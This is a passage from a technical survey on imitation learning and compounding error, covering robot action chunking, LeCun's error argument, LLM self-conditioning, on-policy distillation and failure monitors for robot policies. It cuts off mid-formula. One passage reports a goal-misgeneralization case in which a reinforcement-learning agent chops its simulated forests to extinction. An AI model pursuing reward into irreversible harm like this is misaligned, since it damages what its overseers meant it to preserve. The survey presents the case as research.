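Eight frames at 10 frames per second cover less than a second, but this was enough to change which execution length worked best. Each percentage comes from only 20 trials. For the pill task, the 95% confidence interval is 70–97% for the best policy and 53–89% for the best two-frame policy, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

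Success was lower with 12 frames than with 8. Longer inputs can vary in more ways, so a policy needs more data to learn from them and is more likely to encounter an unfamiliar combination of frames. They also risk causal confusion, which Zeng and colleagues suspect occurred in one version of the block task, where longer memory greatly reduced success overall. The simulator's plain graphics gave the policy few visual features to distinguish one state from another.

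### The dispute over Tool Hang

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on 100 demonstrations of Tool Hang from a deterministic, memoryless expert, and gave the policies the full simulation state instead of camera images. Executing slightly longer chunks still improved success drastically, which the policies' lack of memory can't easily explain. The number of actions the policy predicted had some effect, but the number it executed mattered much more.

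Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict with their own findings. First, the small amount of data would increase compounding error. Second, the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and training used only its successful runs, and they argue that this selection could make the expert non-Markovian in effect.

The small dataset is a plausible reason, because chunks also did better with their own memoryless expert when they used only 100 demonstrations. The two groups therefore largely agree about small datasets. The selection argument is less convincing. If the expert is deterministic and the clone sees the full state, removing failed runs changes which states are in the data but not the action recorded in each. But removing those runs could also remove many of the states close to failure, which would make compounding error worse.

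Lazzati and colleagues studied the question using *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one-step policy, so if chunks worked only by reducing the number of decisions, a delay shouldn't help.

They compared these policies on Robomimic and on LIBERO, a simulation benchmark with 50 human demonstrations per task. Each entry below gives the average success rate for the best chunk or delay length.

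| Benchmark | One action per look | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| LIBERO-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

On LIBERO, acting on old observations worked about as well as executing chunks, or better, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking helps there. Old observations can help in two ways.

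Delayed observations can give a policy some of the information that the person held in memory. In the drawer example, a policy with a ten-step delay sees the arm approaching throughout the ten-step pause and sees it at rest only once the pause is over, so it can learn to pull when it sees the arm at rest. In the LIBERO-90 recordings, the person's action was easiest to predict from the view ten steps earlier. If people had acted only on what they could currently see, an older view could not have been more informative than the current one.

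Old observations can also reduce compounding error, because they come from earlier in the run, when the robot has drifted less. Lazzati and colleagues analyze smooth, deterministic systems with a memoryless expert. In the worst case, a one-step clone's error grows as 2^H over H steps. With chunks or delays of k steps, it grows at most as (k + 1)^(H/k), provided the policy can predict the expert's actions equally well that far ahead. For H = 20 and k = 10, the first factor is about a million and the second is 121. Chunks and delays have the same bound, so making fewer decisions gives chunks no further advantage in this setting.

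Lazzati and colleagues also looked for a link between memory and the benefit of chunking across the 90 LIBERO tasks. For each task, they measured how much better an old view predicted the person's action than the current view did. This measure correlated only weakly with the gain from chunking, and some tasks with little sign of memory still gained a lot. Missing memory therefore can't be the whole explanation. The LIBERO policies were trained on only 50 demonstrations per task, though, and Zeng and colleagues also found a clear role for compounding error when data were scarce.

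On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half of the gain from chunking, while choosing a random delay at each step recovered nearly all of it. Lazzati and colleagues call the extra benefit *implicit ensembling*. A chunked policy learns to predict the same action from many past views, so it acts like a group of predictors whose mistakes partly cancel out. However, averaging those predictions gave only 42% success on Tool Hang, so ordinary averaging can't account for the gain. The researchers conclude that the random choice itself matters, but they don't fully explain why.

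Stronger support for ensembling comes from combining several separately trained networks. With action chunks, this raised success on Tool Hang from 75% to 88%, and on Transport, another Robomimic task, from 13% to 42%. However, the engineer has to train and run every network.

Random delays also matched or beat chunks in three tasks on a real arm, each with 50 human demonstrations and 50 test runs per method. All of these experiments used 15 to 20 decisions per second. Delayed policies did worse than chunks at 50 to 60 decisions per second. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that this is because people update visually guided movements only about 2 to 10 times a second, so several consecutive actions recorded at the higher rate come from the same update.

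The two 2026 studies still disagree about long memory. Lazzati and colleagues say that policies conditioned on their full history typically perform very poorly, while Zeng and colleagues made long inputs work in most of their tasks, usually with at least 200 demonstrations. The amount of data may explain this difference too. Repeating the Tool Hang test with a memoryless expert and several hundred more demonstrations would help to settle the dispute, but neither study did this.

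### Collecting examples of recovery

A robot still needs examples of what to do after it misses a socket or bumps into an obstacle. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) describes takeovers, in which a person takes control of the robot, as a common way to collect these examples. This tends to work well, although a long takeover can bring the robot into states the policy would not have reached by itself. Some newer systems give the person a controller that follows the robot's movements and transmits forces. The person can then correct the robot by pushing on the controller while the policy keeps running, so the corrections stay closer to the states the policy reaches by itself.

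These methods require a lot of human work. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that each attempt on a real robot takes time, equipment and often a person to supervise it or reset the scene. A failed attempt may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue. Reinforcement learning on real robots has the same drawbacks, but it also lets a robot learn from attempts that nobody corrected, and large robot models have begun to use such data. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, presented its π*0.6 model in 2025 as learning from experience.

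Wang and Kantor designed Policy-Calibrated DAgger to get more out of each correction by adding noise that matches the policy's own errors. DART had the same aim, but it disturbed the expert's controls. In Policy-Calibrated DAgger, a program adds the noise in four steps after the corrections have been recorded.

1. The program records takeovers, as in HG-DAgger.
2. It shows the policy observations from a recorded correction and compares the predicted chunks with what the expert did next. This reveals the directions in which the policy tends to err.
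3. It estimates in simulation how far those errors would carry the robot when the policy acts for itself.
4. It shifts the recorded states by random amounts that match these estimates, generates short paths back to the expert's route, and trains the policy on both the original and the new examples.

The third step is difficult because a weak policy soon leaves the expert's route. It may pass an obstacle on the left where the expert passed on the right, which makes the distance between the two routes a poor measure of error. Averaging their actions could steer the robot into the obstacle. Instead, the program adds noise to the expert's action chunk and has the diffusion policy remove it. The result stays close to the expert's actions when there is little noise and moves towards what the policy would have done alone as the noise increases. This keeps the simulated robot near the recorded route,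 and the program then adjusts its estimate to allow for the expert's influence.

Wang and Kantor tested the method on an arm reaching for an engine lever through a narrow, cluttered space, in a photorealistic simulator and a simpler two-dimensional one. It did better than training on the corrections without noise, and it matched the best fixed noise level. The method therefore mainly saves engineers the work of finding that level by training and testing a policy at each one. A planning program with access to the simulator's internal state stood in for the human expert, so the tests don't measure how many hours of human work the method would save.

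The method has to discard any correction shorter than one action chunk, because the policy learns to predict whole chunks. If a chunk lasts a second, a half-second nudge provides no training example, even if it prevented a collision.

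## 2022–2026: Language models as imitators of text

Robot teams have to record demonstrations, and a few hundred can take hours. A language model has far more to imitate, because every text records its writer's choices. The model predicts the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the expert is whoever wrote the training text. Training minimizes log loss, which means raising the probability the model gives to each token the writer chose. Next-token prediction is therefore behavioral cloning, and Foster and colleagues count text generation among the uses of imitation learning. Text is easier to imitate than steering in one way, because tokens are discrete and the model can match the writer's choice exactly.

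During training, the context always comes from the human writer. Even if the model would have chosen the wrong fifth token, the program supplies the writer's fifth token before the model predicts the sixth. When the model writes on its own, its fifth token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Language researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and it is the same covariate shift that affects the cloned driver.

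*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) groups the early remedies with DAgger, since they all expose the learner to its own outputs. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, replaces some of the writer's tokens in the training context with the model's own predictions. The target is still the writer's next token, though, which may no longer fit. If the text reads "the keys were on the table" and the model replaces "keys" with "key", the target is still "were". In DAgger, the expert would provide a new target for the changed context. Sequence-level training, from about the same time, has the model write whole outputs and scores them.

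The quadratic bound also has a version for text. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst-case difference of order H²ε over H tokens for a student model that differs from its teacher by at most ε per token on the teacher's own text. This is looser than necessary, because the proof of the 2010 bound already shows that the chance of any departure from the teacher is at most Hε.

### LeCun's argument

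Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, used a simpler calculation to argue that language models of this kind are doomed. Let ε be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct (n counts tokens here, not demonstrations) is then

(1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 0.001, this is about 37% when n = 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 when n = 10,000. Better training can reduce ε, but halving it only doubles the length the model can generate with the same chance of success.

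In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and lists three assumptions behind it: errors are independent, their rate is the same at every position, and they can't be corrected. Under these assumptions, a mistake doesn't make the next one more likely, so the formula doesn't model compounding errors in the strict sense. Its prediction is pessimistic because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

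**Independence** fails if some questions are harder than others. Suppose the model's error rate is 1% per token on a tenth of all questions and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.001, but the model gets 90% of the questions right at 1,000 tokens, and also at 10,000. A long run of correct tokens is evidence of an easy question, so the chance of an error at the next token falls. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

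**A constant rate** is also doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, carry most of the risk, while nearby words largely determine the rest. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer becomes

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k),

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the others. They cite a study that found about 9% of tokens in natural text to be key.

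Splitting the tokens this way changes little by itself. If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens, with an error rate of 1% on those and 0.01% on the others, the chance of a correct answer is again 37%. The split helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. The next table assumes a 1% error rate on key tokens and none on the others, so the chance of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens is 40%.

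| How the number of key tokens grows | Key tokens in 10,000 | Chance that all 10,000 tokens are correct |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 6% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% |
| Stops at 90 | 90 | 40% |

Arbuzov and colleagues expect one of the last three rows to apply, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. But the 9% figure is a share of the text, which, taken literally, implies the first row. They acknowledge that they argue for these curves from supporting evidence and haven't fitted them to data.

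The error rate could also rise. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which earlier errors in the context make later ones more likely. If the rate starts at q and c is the strength of this effect, the rate at step t is about q(1 + c)^(t−1). With q = 0.001 and c = 0.01, it is 0.27% at step 100 and 14% at step 500. This would be compounding error in the full sense, but the paper offers the formula as an intuition and doesn't estimate q or c.

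The assumption that errors are irreversible matters most. Miranda proposes an alternative in which the model can go off track but has some chance of returning at each step. If it leaves the track with probability 0.001 per token and returns with probability 0.01, it is on track about 91% of the time, however long the answer. A checking program, such as one that verifies formal proofs, can make returning easier by rejecting a bad step so that the model tries again. Miranda suggests testing which of the two formulas better fits real systems but reports no results. Theorists still assume irreversibility. For example, *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures quality in a way that prevents later tokens from undoing an error.

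In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun defines an error as a token that leaves the tree of correct answers. If a model writes a wrong step, then corrects it and reaches an acceptable answer, the wrong step never left the tree. ε is therefore the rate of mistakes that rule out a correct answer, which may be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes, and the formula doesn't give its value.

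In the comments on the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, one participant accepts that a model's text can move away from its training distribution but disputes that it must therefore become incoherent or false.

LeCun hasn't changed his conclusion. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated at a New York University seminar in September 2025 that autoregressive language models are "doomed". Two months later he left Meta and founded AMI, a company that develops models of the physical world. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as accepting that language models are becoming very good at writing code, but not that they will lead to human-level intelligence. The objections in that report, that language models lack grounding in the physical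 world and lasting memory, don't depend on the (1 − ε)^n formula. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he still considered language models a dead end in July 2026.

### Models that read their own mistakes

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's error rate changes during a long task. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps many five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

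A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. One error therefore doesn't automatically make all later turns wrong, so a rising error rate must have another cause.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when it answered without written reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

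This could happen because long contexts are harder to use, or because the context contains the model's own errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a set containing a chosen proportion of errors, then tested the model at turn 100. When the set had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the proportion of errors rose. Larger models handled long contexts better but were no less sensitive to errors in them. The researchers call this sensitivity *self-conditioning*.

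*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) had similarly found that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when given the correct earlier digits than when they had written those digits themselves.

Self-conditioning may come from good imitation rather than from unfamiliar states. In ordinary text, a wrong sum is more likely to follow a list of wrong sums than a list of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models continue their own errors because they predict the most likely continuation, which larger models do better. The closest parallel in driving is a cloned policy that keeps braking because its last action was to brake.

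By contrast, versions of Qwen3 trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong record as with a correct one. The training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. But the system also removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have solved each turn from scratch. Deleting old turns from the context also helped ordinary models, and this task allows it because only the latest total matters. Asking models to check their previous total was less reliable, since some made new mistakes while checking.

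The researchers also tested how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Even the largest models managed no more than about six without written reasoning. When models could reason in writing, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent and irreversible, GPT-5's result would imply one error in about 9,800 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet's one in about 1,900. At such low error rates, a tiny improvement in per-step accuracy allows a much longer task.

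Because adding numbers is much simpler than most work people give to language models, Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated records of failed runs on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. Nobody altered the context in those runs, so the records don't show that earlier errors caused the later ones.

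The research organization METR tests models on longer and more realistic tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. If failures came at a constant rate, these figures would mean that the chance of failure per minute of task fell from about 1.2% to 0.2%. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

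Writing one token at a time doesn't prevent a system from completing long tasks. However, developers also train these models by reinforcement learning, which gives them practice in correcting their own mistakes. METR's results therefore don't show how long a task a model trained only to imitate text could complete.

### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains one language model, the student, to imitate another, usually larger model, the teacher. Ordinarily, the student learns to copy text that the teacher has written, which is behavioral cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* cites DAgger as an inspiration for this method.

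1. The student writes an answer to a question.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens, given the text before it.
3. The program takes the logarithm of the student's probability for each token and subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's. The result is the penalty for that token.
4. The program adjusts the student to make tokens with high penalties less likely.

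If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. If both give it 0.5, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's own texts is the *reverse KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models behave identically.

As in DAgger, the student trains on the states it reaches, but this teacher only scores the student's action instead of supplying the right one. Text avoids two of DAgger's practical problems, because the teacher is a program that can score millions of tokens and a bad answer written during training does no damage. Scoring is also fast, since the teacher can process a finished answer in one pass instead of writing its own token by token.

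In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooks that the ice will melt. The teacher model's scores penalize the tokens that start the wrong line of reasoning. They do not penalize the wrong final answer, because it is predictable from the text before it. DAgger has the same limitation, since expert labels collected after a car has gone over a cliff do not identify the mistake that sent it over.

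The Qwen team reported these scores on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, for a model that had already gone through ordinary distillation.

| Further training | Score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | Not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning typically provides feedback only on whether the student's whole answer was right, while the teacher scores every token. This may account for much of the difference in compute.

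In Thinking Machines Lab's own experiment, on-policy distillation raised a student's score on the same problems from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 questions. The company estimates ordinary distillation would have needed about 2 million questions and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The factor of 9 assumes the teacher's texts already exist, while the factor of 30 includes the computation needed to generate them. Both factors rely on extrapolating a trend beyond 400,000 questions. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of training on the student's own text, because the two methods use different losses.

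In the *DistillLens* (2026) experiments, on-policy distillation methods gave better results than training on fixed texts but usually trained more slowly. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities for every possible token also takes a lot of memory when answers are long. Thinking Machines Lab avoids this by scoring only the token the student chose.

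### When the teacher is off-distribution

DAgger's guarantee takes the expert's labels as given. But a language-model teacher is also a learned policy, and a weak student's muddled text may be unlike the teacher's training data. The teacher's scores may then be unreliable where the student most needs help. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) proposes first using reinforcement learning to train the teacher to continue texts that the student began.

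This problem may be worse when the student is much smaller than the teacher. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests a modified method called IW-OPD on students of several sizes. IW-OPD outperformed the standard method by 4.0% when student and teacher were the same size, and by 14.9% when the teacher was 6.7 times larger.

The teacher can also write several tokens from a point the student has reached, instead of scoring just one. According to *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026), longer continuations reduce the uncertainty in the teacher's guidance, but each added token takes the text further from what the student would have written. A long human takeover of a robot has the same drawback. The paper's method therefore adds short continuations only at selected points and adjusts how much the student learns from each one.

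### Expert corrections for software agents

A software agent is a language model that fixes bugs by searching files, editing code and running tests, in up to 80 turns. If it looks in the wrong file early, everything it reads afterwards may differ from the expert runs it was trained to imitate. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues converted runs by the student model and the expert into numerical representations and found that the gap between them grew during a run.

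Their remedy resembles a takeover in robotics. The student starts fixing a bug, and after a random number of turns, up to 30, a stronger expert model takes over and finishes the repair. The student trains only on the expert's turns, and only from runs in which the repaired code passes all the tests. In one run, the student searched for 29 turns without finding the bug. The expert then found it, wrote a fix and tested it, which gave the student an example of recovering from a failed search.

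In DAgger, the expert usually gives only the next action, so no one finds out whether the expert's advice would have solved the problem. Letting the expert finish the problem shows whether it would have, but the expert's actions then produce most of the later states, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that DAgger's no-regret guarantee no longer applies.

They tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Compared with training on complete expert runs, it raised the success rate by 14% in relative terms for a student model with 7 billion parameters and by 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger student solved 40.0% of the tasks. A rival model trained on expert runs solved 36.4% in the researchers' own test, but its developers had reported 40.2%. The comparison between training methods is therefore stronger evidence that the corrections help than the comparison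 with the rival model.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the 2011 algorithm. At each turn, either the student or the teacher acts, chosen at random, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The teacher's labels are ordinary text, so the teacher can be a commercial model whose token probabilities aren't available.

Li and colleagues expected this to help most early in training, when a weak student acting alone soon fails and the teacher has only failing attempts to score. The teacher had 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, the smaller student solved 27.3% of the tasks after DAgger training and 23.4% after on-policy distillation, while the larger solved 29.8% and 26.2%. The advantage was smaller on 100 tasks held out from the training collection, where the smaller and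 larger DAgger students solved 17 and 19, and the students trained by on-policy distillation solved 16 each.

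## Whether drift ends in harmless incoherence or a crash

A software agent that drifts in a code project usually leaves a bug unfixed and wastes some computing, but a cloned driver that drifts at speed can kill someone. Most of the bounds in earlier sections don't distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones, because they cap the cost of each decision at 1. At 20 decisions a second, a minute stuck on a grass verge and a minute overturned in a ditch both have a total cost of 1,200.

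### Three ways a departure can end

A *departure* here means that the policy enters states the demonstrations don't cover. It can end in three ways.

- *Recovery*: the policy gets back to familiar states and carries on with the task.
- *Stall*: the agent stops or moves around aimlessly and the task fails, but a reset puts everything right. Mario stuck against an obstacle and the robot arm that endlessly realigned a table leg were both stalls.
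- *Irreversible harm*: something breaks, someone gets hurt, or the agent changes something that nobody can restore.

The same mistake can have different consequences depending on the setting. Super Tux Kart returned a kart to the track after it fell off, but a car that drives off a mountain road can crash.

Suppose a policy has a 0.001 chance of a departure at each step of a 1,000-step task. If it never recovers, every run with at least one departure ends badly, which is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of runs. If it recovers quickly from nine departures in ten, the chance of an unrecovered one is 0.0001 per step, and 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%, of runs end badly. Making departures ten times rarer would have the same effect.

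Whether a run that ends badly stalls or crashes then depends on the surroundings. The first column of this table lists invented shares, and the other columns give the percentage of all runs that end in irreversible harm.

| Unrecovered departures that do irreversible harm | Policy never recovers | Policy recovers nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 19% | 2.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 8.6% |

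A policy that never recovers but operates in safe surroundings does harm in about one run in 160, compared with about one run in 12 for a policy that nearly always recovers but operates in dangerous surroundings. The second policy would still rank higher on success rate alone.

### What the surroundings contribute

Whether drift is harmless depends largely on whether doing nothing is safe. An idle robot arm normally holds its position, so a policy that freezes just leaves the table half-built. The forest drone's policy controlled only sideways motion, so with an output of zero the drone would have kept flying forward into the next tree. Cutting the motors would have dropped it. A drone's policy can safely stop acting only while another controller keeps the drone hovering, and the battery limits how long that can last.

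The danger of a stopped car depends on where it stops. Waiting too long at a green light mostly annoys the drivers behind, but the same stop just past a bend on a fast road is dangerous. If drivers come round the bend at 30 metres per second and can see 60 metres ahead, they can't brake in time, because stopping at 7 metres per second squared would take 64 metres even with instant reactions. They have two seconds to react and steer away.

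Speed matters because the energy in a collision grows with the square of the speed. A 1,500-kilogram car carries about 170 kilojoules at 15 metres per second and less than 2 at walking pace. Higher speed also leaves less time to correct a steering error. Tight spaces reduce the safety margin too. On the narrow staircase landings in *ELLIPSE*, a slight error in the planned path can have severe consequences.

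A high recoverability cost, u, means that some states have no way back. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a reinforcement learning agent earns reward for chopping trees in a small simulated world, where new trees grow faster the more trees remain. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always increased its reward. As it improved, it cleared most of its worlds completely, and its reward fell to almost nothing. The new situation came from the agent's growing skill, not from its mistakes. The agent eventually learned to chop sustainably in worlds where trees could slowly regrow from nothing, but in worlds where they couldn't, it drove them to extinction and no later learning could help.

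An agent's force and access limit the damage it can do. An arm with weak motors can't crush much, and a software agent that can only propose edits can't delete a customer database. An agent with the database password can delete it in one step, even if the agent is no more confused at that step than it was during a hundred harmless ones before it.

The last safeguard is anything that stops the agent in time, such as a fence, a limit on motor force or a person with a switch. People and programs can step in only if they detect the failure, and how long they have to do so depends on the kind of failure.

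### Erratic motion and lack of progress

Success rates often count both stalls and crashes as failures, as in the NoCrash driving benchmark. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) divides the failures of cloned robot policies into two groups. In an *erratic failure*, the policy keeps changing its plan, and the robot may knock things over or hit its surroundings. In a *task progression failure*, the policy acts consistently but doesn't solve the task, for example because the robot stalls or puts an object in the wrong place.

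Their monitor, Sentinel, has a separate detector for each group. The detector for erratic failures uses the overlap between action chunks. If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes 8, its next prediction also covers the remaining 8, and a steady policy should predict much the same actions for them. A single pair of predictions can differ even when nothing is wrong, since a diffusion policy may predict a path around either side of an obstacle. The detector therefore samples many chunks at each point and measures how much the distributions from consecutive predictions differ over the overlap. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95% of successful practice runs stayed below. This keeps false alarms to about 5% on further runs of the same kind.

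The second detector gives a vision-language model, such as GPT-4o, a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. The model then reports whether the robot is failing.

In a simulated task where two robots close a box, the consistency detector caught 99% of the failures in tests of erratic behavior, and the video detector caught 77%. In simulated tests where the failures were mostly a lack of progress, the consistency detector caught only 44%, but the two together caught 93%. In a real chair-pushing task, the consistency detector caught 8 of 10 failures, the video detector caught 9, and the combination caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

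These are detection rates, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is. Agia and colleagues chose test conditions that would produce one kind or the other, and the box task produced both, depending on how they changed it. Their two groups also don't correspond exactly to crashes and stalls, because a robot can act consistently and still break a glass by placing it beyond the edge of a table.

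The box task also shows that a departure doesn't always lead to failure. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Detectors that only compared the robot's observations with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in all of these runs, including the successful ones.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine a check for unfamiliar states with a check for inconsistent actions. They monitor vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Let f be the network's internal features just before its output layer, μ their average over the training data and Σ their covariance, which describes how they normally vary together. The check for unfamiliar states calculates

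(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

the squared *Mahalanobis distance*. With a single feature, this is the square of how many standard deviations the feature lies from its average. The check for inconsistent actions measures the mismatch between overlapping chunks and divides it by the robot's speed, because a centimetre matters more in a slow, precise movement. It then averages over time, since a single change of plan can be harmless.

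Seligmann and colleagues tested two models, π0.5 and X-VLA, on six real tasks with about 80 runs each. The scores below combine how many failures a detector catches with how many of its alarms are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Task and model | Inconsistent actions | Unfamiliar features | Alarm from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
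| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

Neither signal is reliable everywhere, and the same task can be easy to monitor with one model and hard with the other. The consistency measure from Agia and colleagues varied even more, scoring 0.98 on the cups and 0.18 on the drawer with X-VLA.

### What an alarm can achieve

After an alarm, something safer has to take over. In *SAFE* (2025), another project on detecting the failures of vision-language-action models, the robot either abandons the task or a person takes control. Abandoning the task turns a possible crash into a stall, if stopping is safe. If it isn't, the engineer needs a *fallback controller*, a simpler program that can do something like keep a drone hovering or bring a car to the side of the road. The fallback has to work from the states in which the clone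 fails, so testing it only from the middle of the lane would repeat the mistake made in training the clone.

The monitor also has to act in time. In Agia and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond. The cloned car in the first section went from a half-degree error to the edge of its lane in three and a half seconds, so a video monitor that slow would be useless there. It is fast enough for an arm hovering over a table leg, and they use it only for such failures.

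Seligmann and colleagues warn that a slow monitor can cause failures, because the extra computation delays the robot's actions and the delay may push it into unfamiliar states. Some competing detectors needed 32 sampled action chunks for every prediction and were too slow to run live on the robot, so the researchers tested them on recorded runs.

A policy could also detect trouble itself by estimating its own uncertainty, but this estimate is often least accurate in unfamiliar states, where it matters most. The network in *ELLIPSE* predicts a path up a staircase and how far off the path might be. Its uncertainty estimates were about right on the training data but overconfident on the test data, because the network had learned how large its errors were in familiar states. *ELLIPSE* rescales the estimates using separate recordings, which helps only if the errors in those recordings resemble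 the errors in use. When uncertainty is high, the robot's planner gives new predictions less weight and relies more on earlier, confident ones. This is a milder response than stopping and may be enough to get past an occasional bad prediction.

### An imitator that defers when uncertain

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that hands decisions back to the expert when its prediction of the expert's action is uncertain. It starts with a list of rules the expert might be following, assigns each a probability, and updates the probabilities whenever the expert acts. At each step it does the following.

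1. It ranks the rules by probability. It keeps a rule if its probability is at least a small fraction, α, of the combined probability of that rule and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept rules gives to that action.
3. It chooses among the actions with these lowest probabilities. They may add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it lets the expert decide.

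Suppose the imitator has kept two rules for predicting the expert. Under the first, the expert brakes with probability 0.9 and swerves with probability 0.1. Under the second, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it brakes with probability 0.6, swerves with probability 0.1 and asks the expert with the remaining probability of 0.3. It would never ask if the two rules agreed, and it would always ask if they had no action in common.

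Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator chose among about half a million possible rules. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it queried the expert an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 simulations.

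The accompanying theorem limits the chance that the imitator causes an event, such as a crash, that would be very unlikely with the expert in charge. This limit approaches zero as the expert's own chance of causing the event does. DAgger's guarantee limits an average cost and assumes that the learner can start again after each run. This theorem needs no restarts, so it could apply to an agent with only one car, and it holds however bad the event is.

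The limit falls extremely slowly, however. Let p be the expert's chance of causing the event within t steps. For tiny p, the limit on the imitator's chance is roughly

t²s / (log(1/p))³, with s = A(24/w + 12)/α³,

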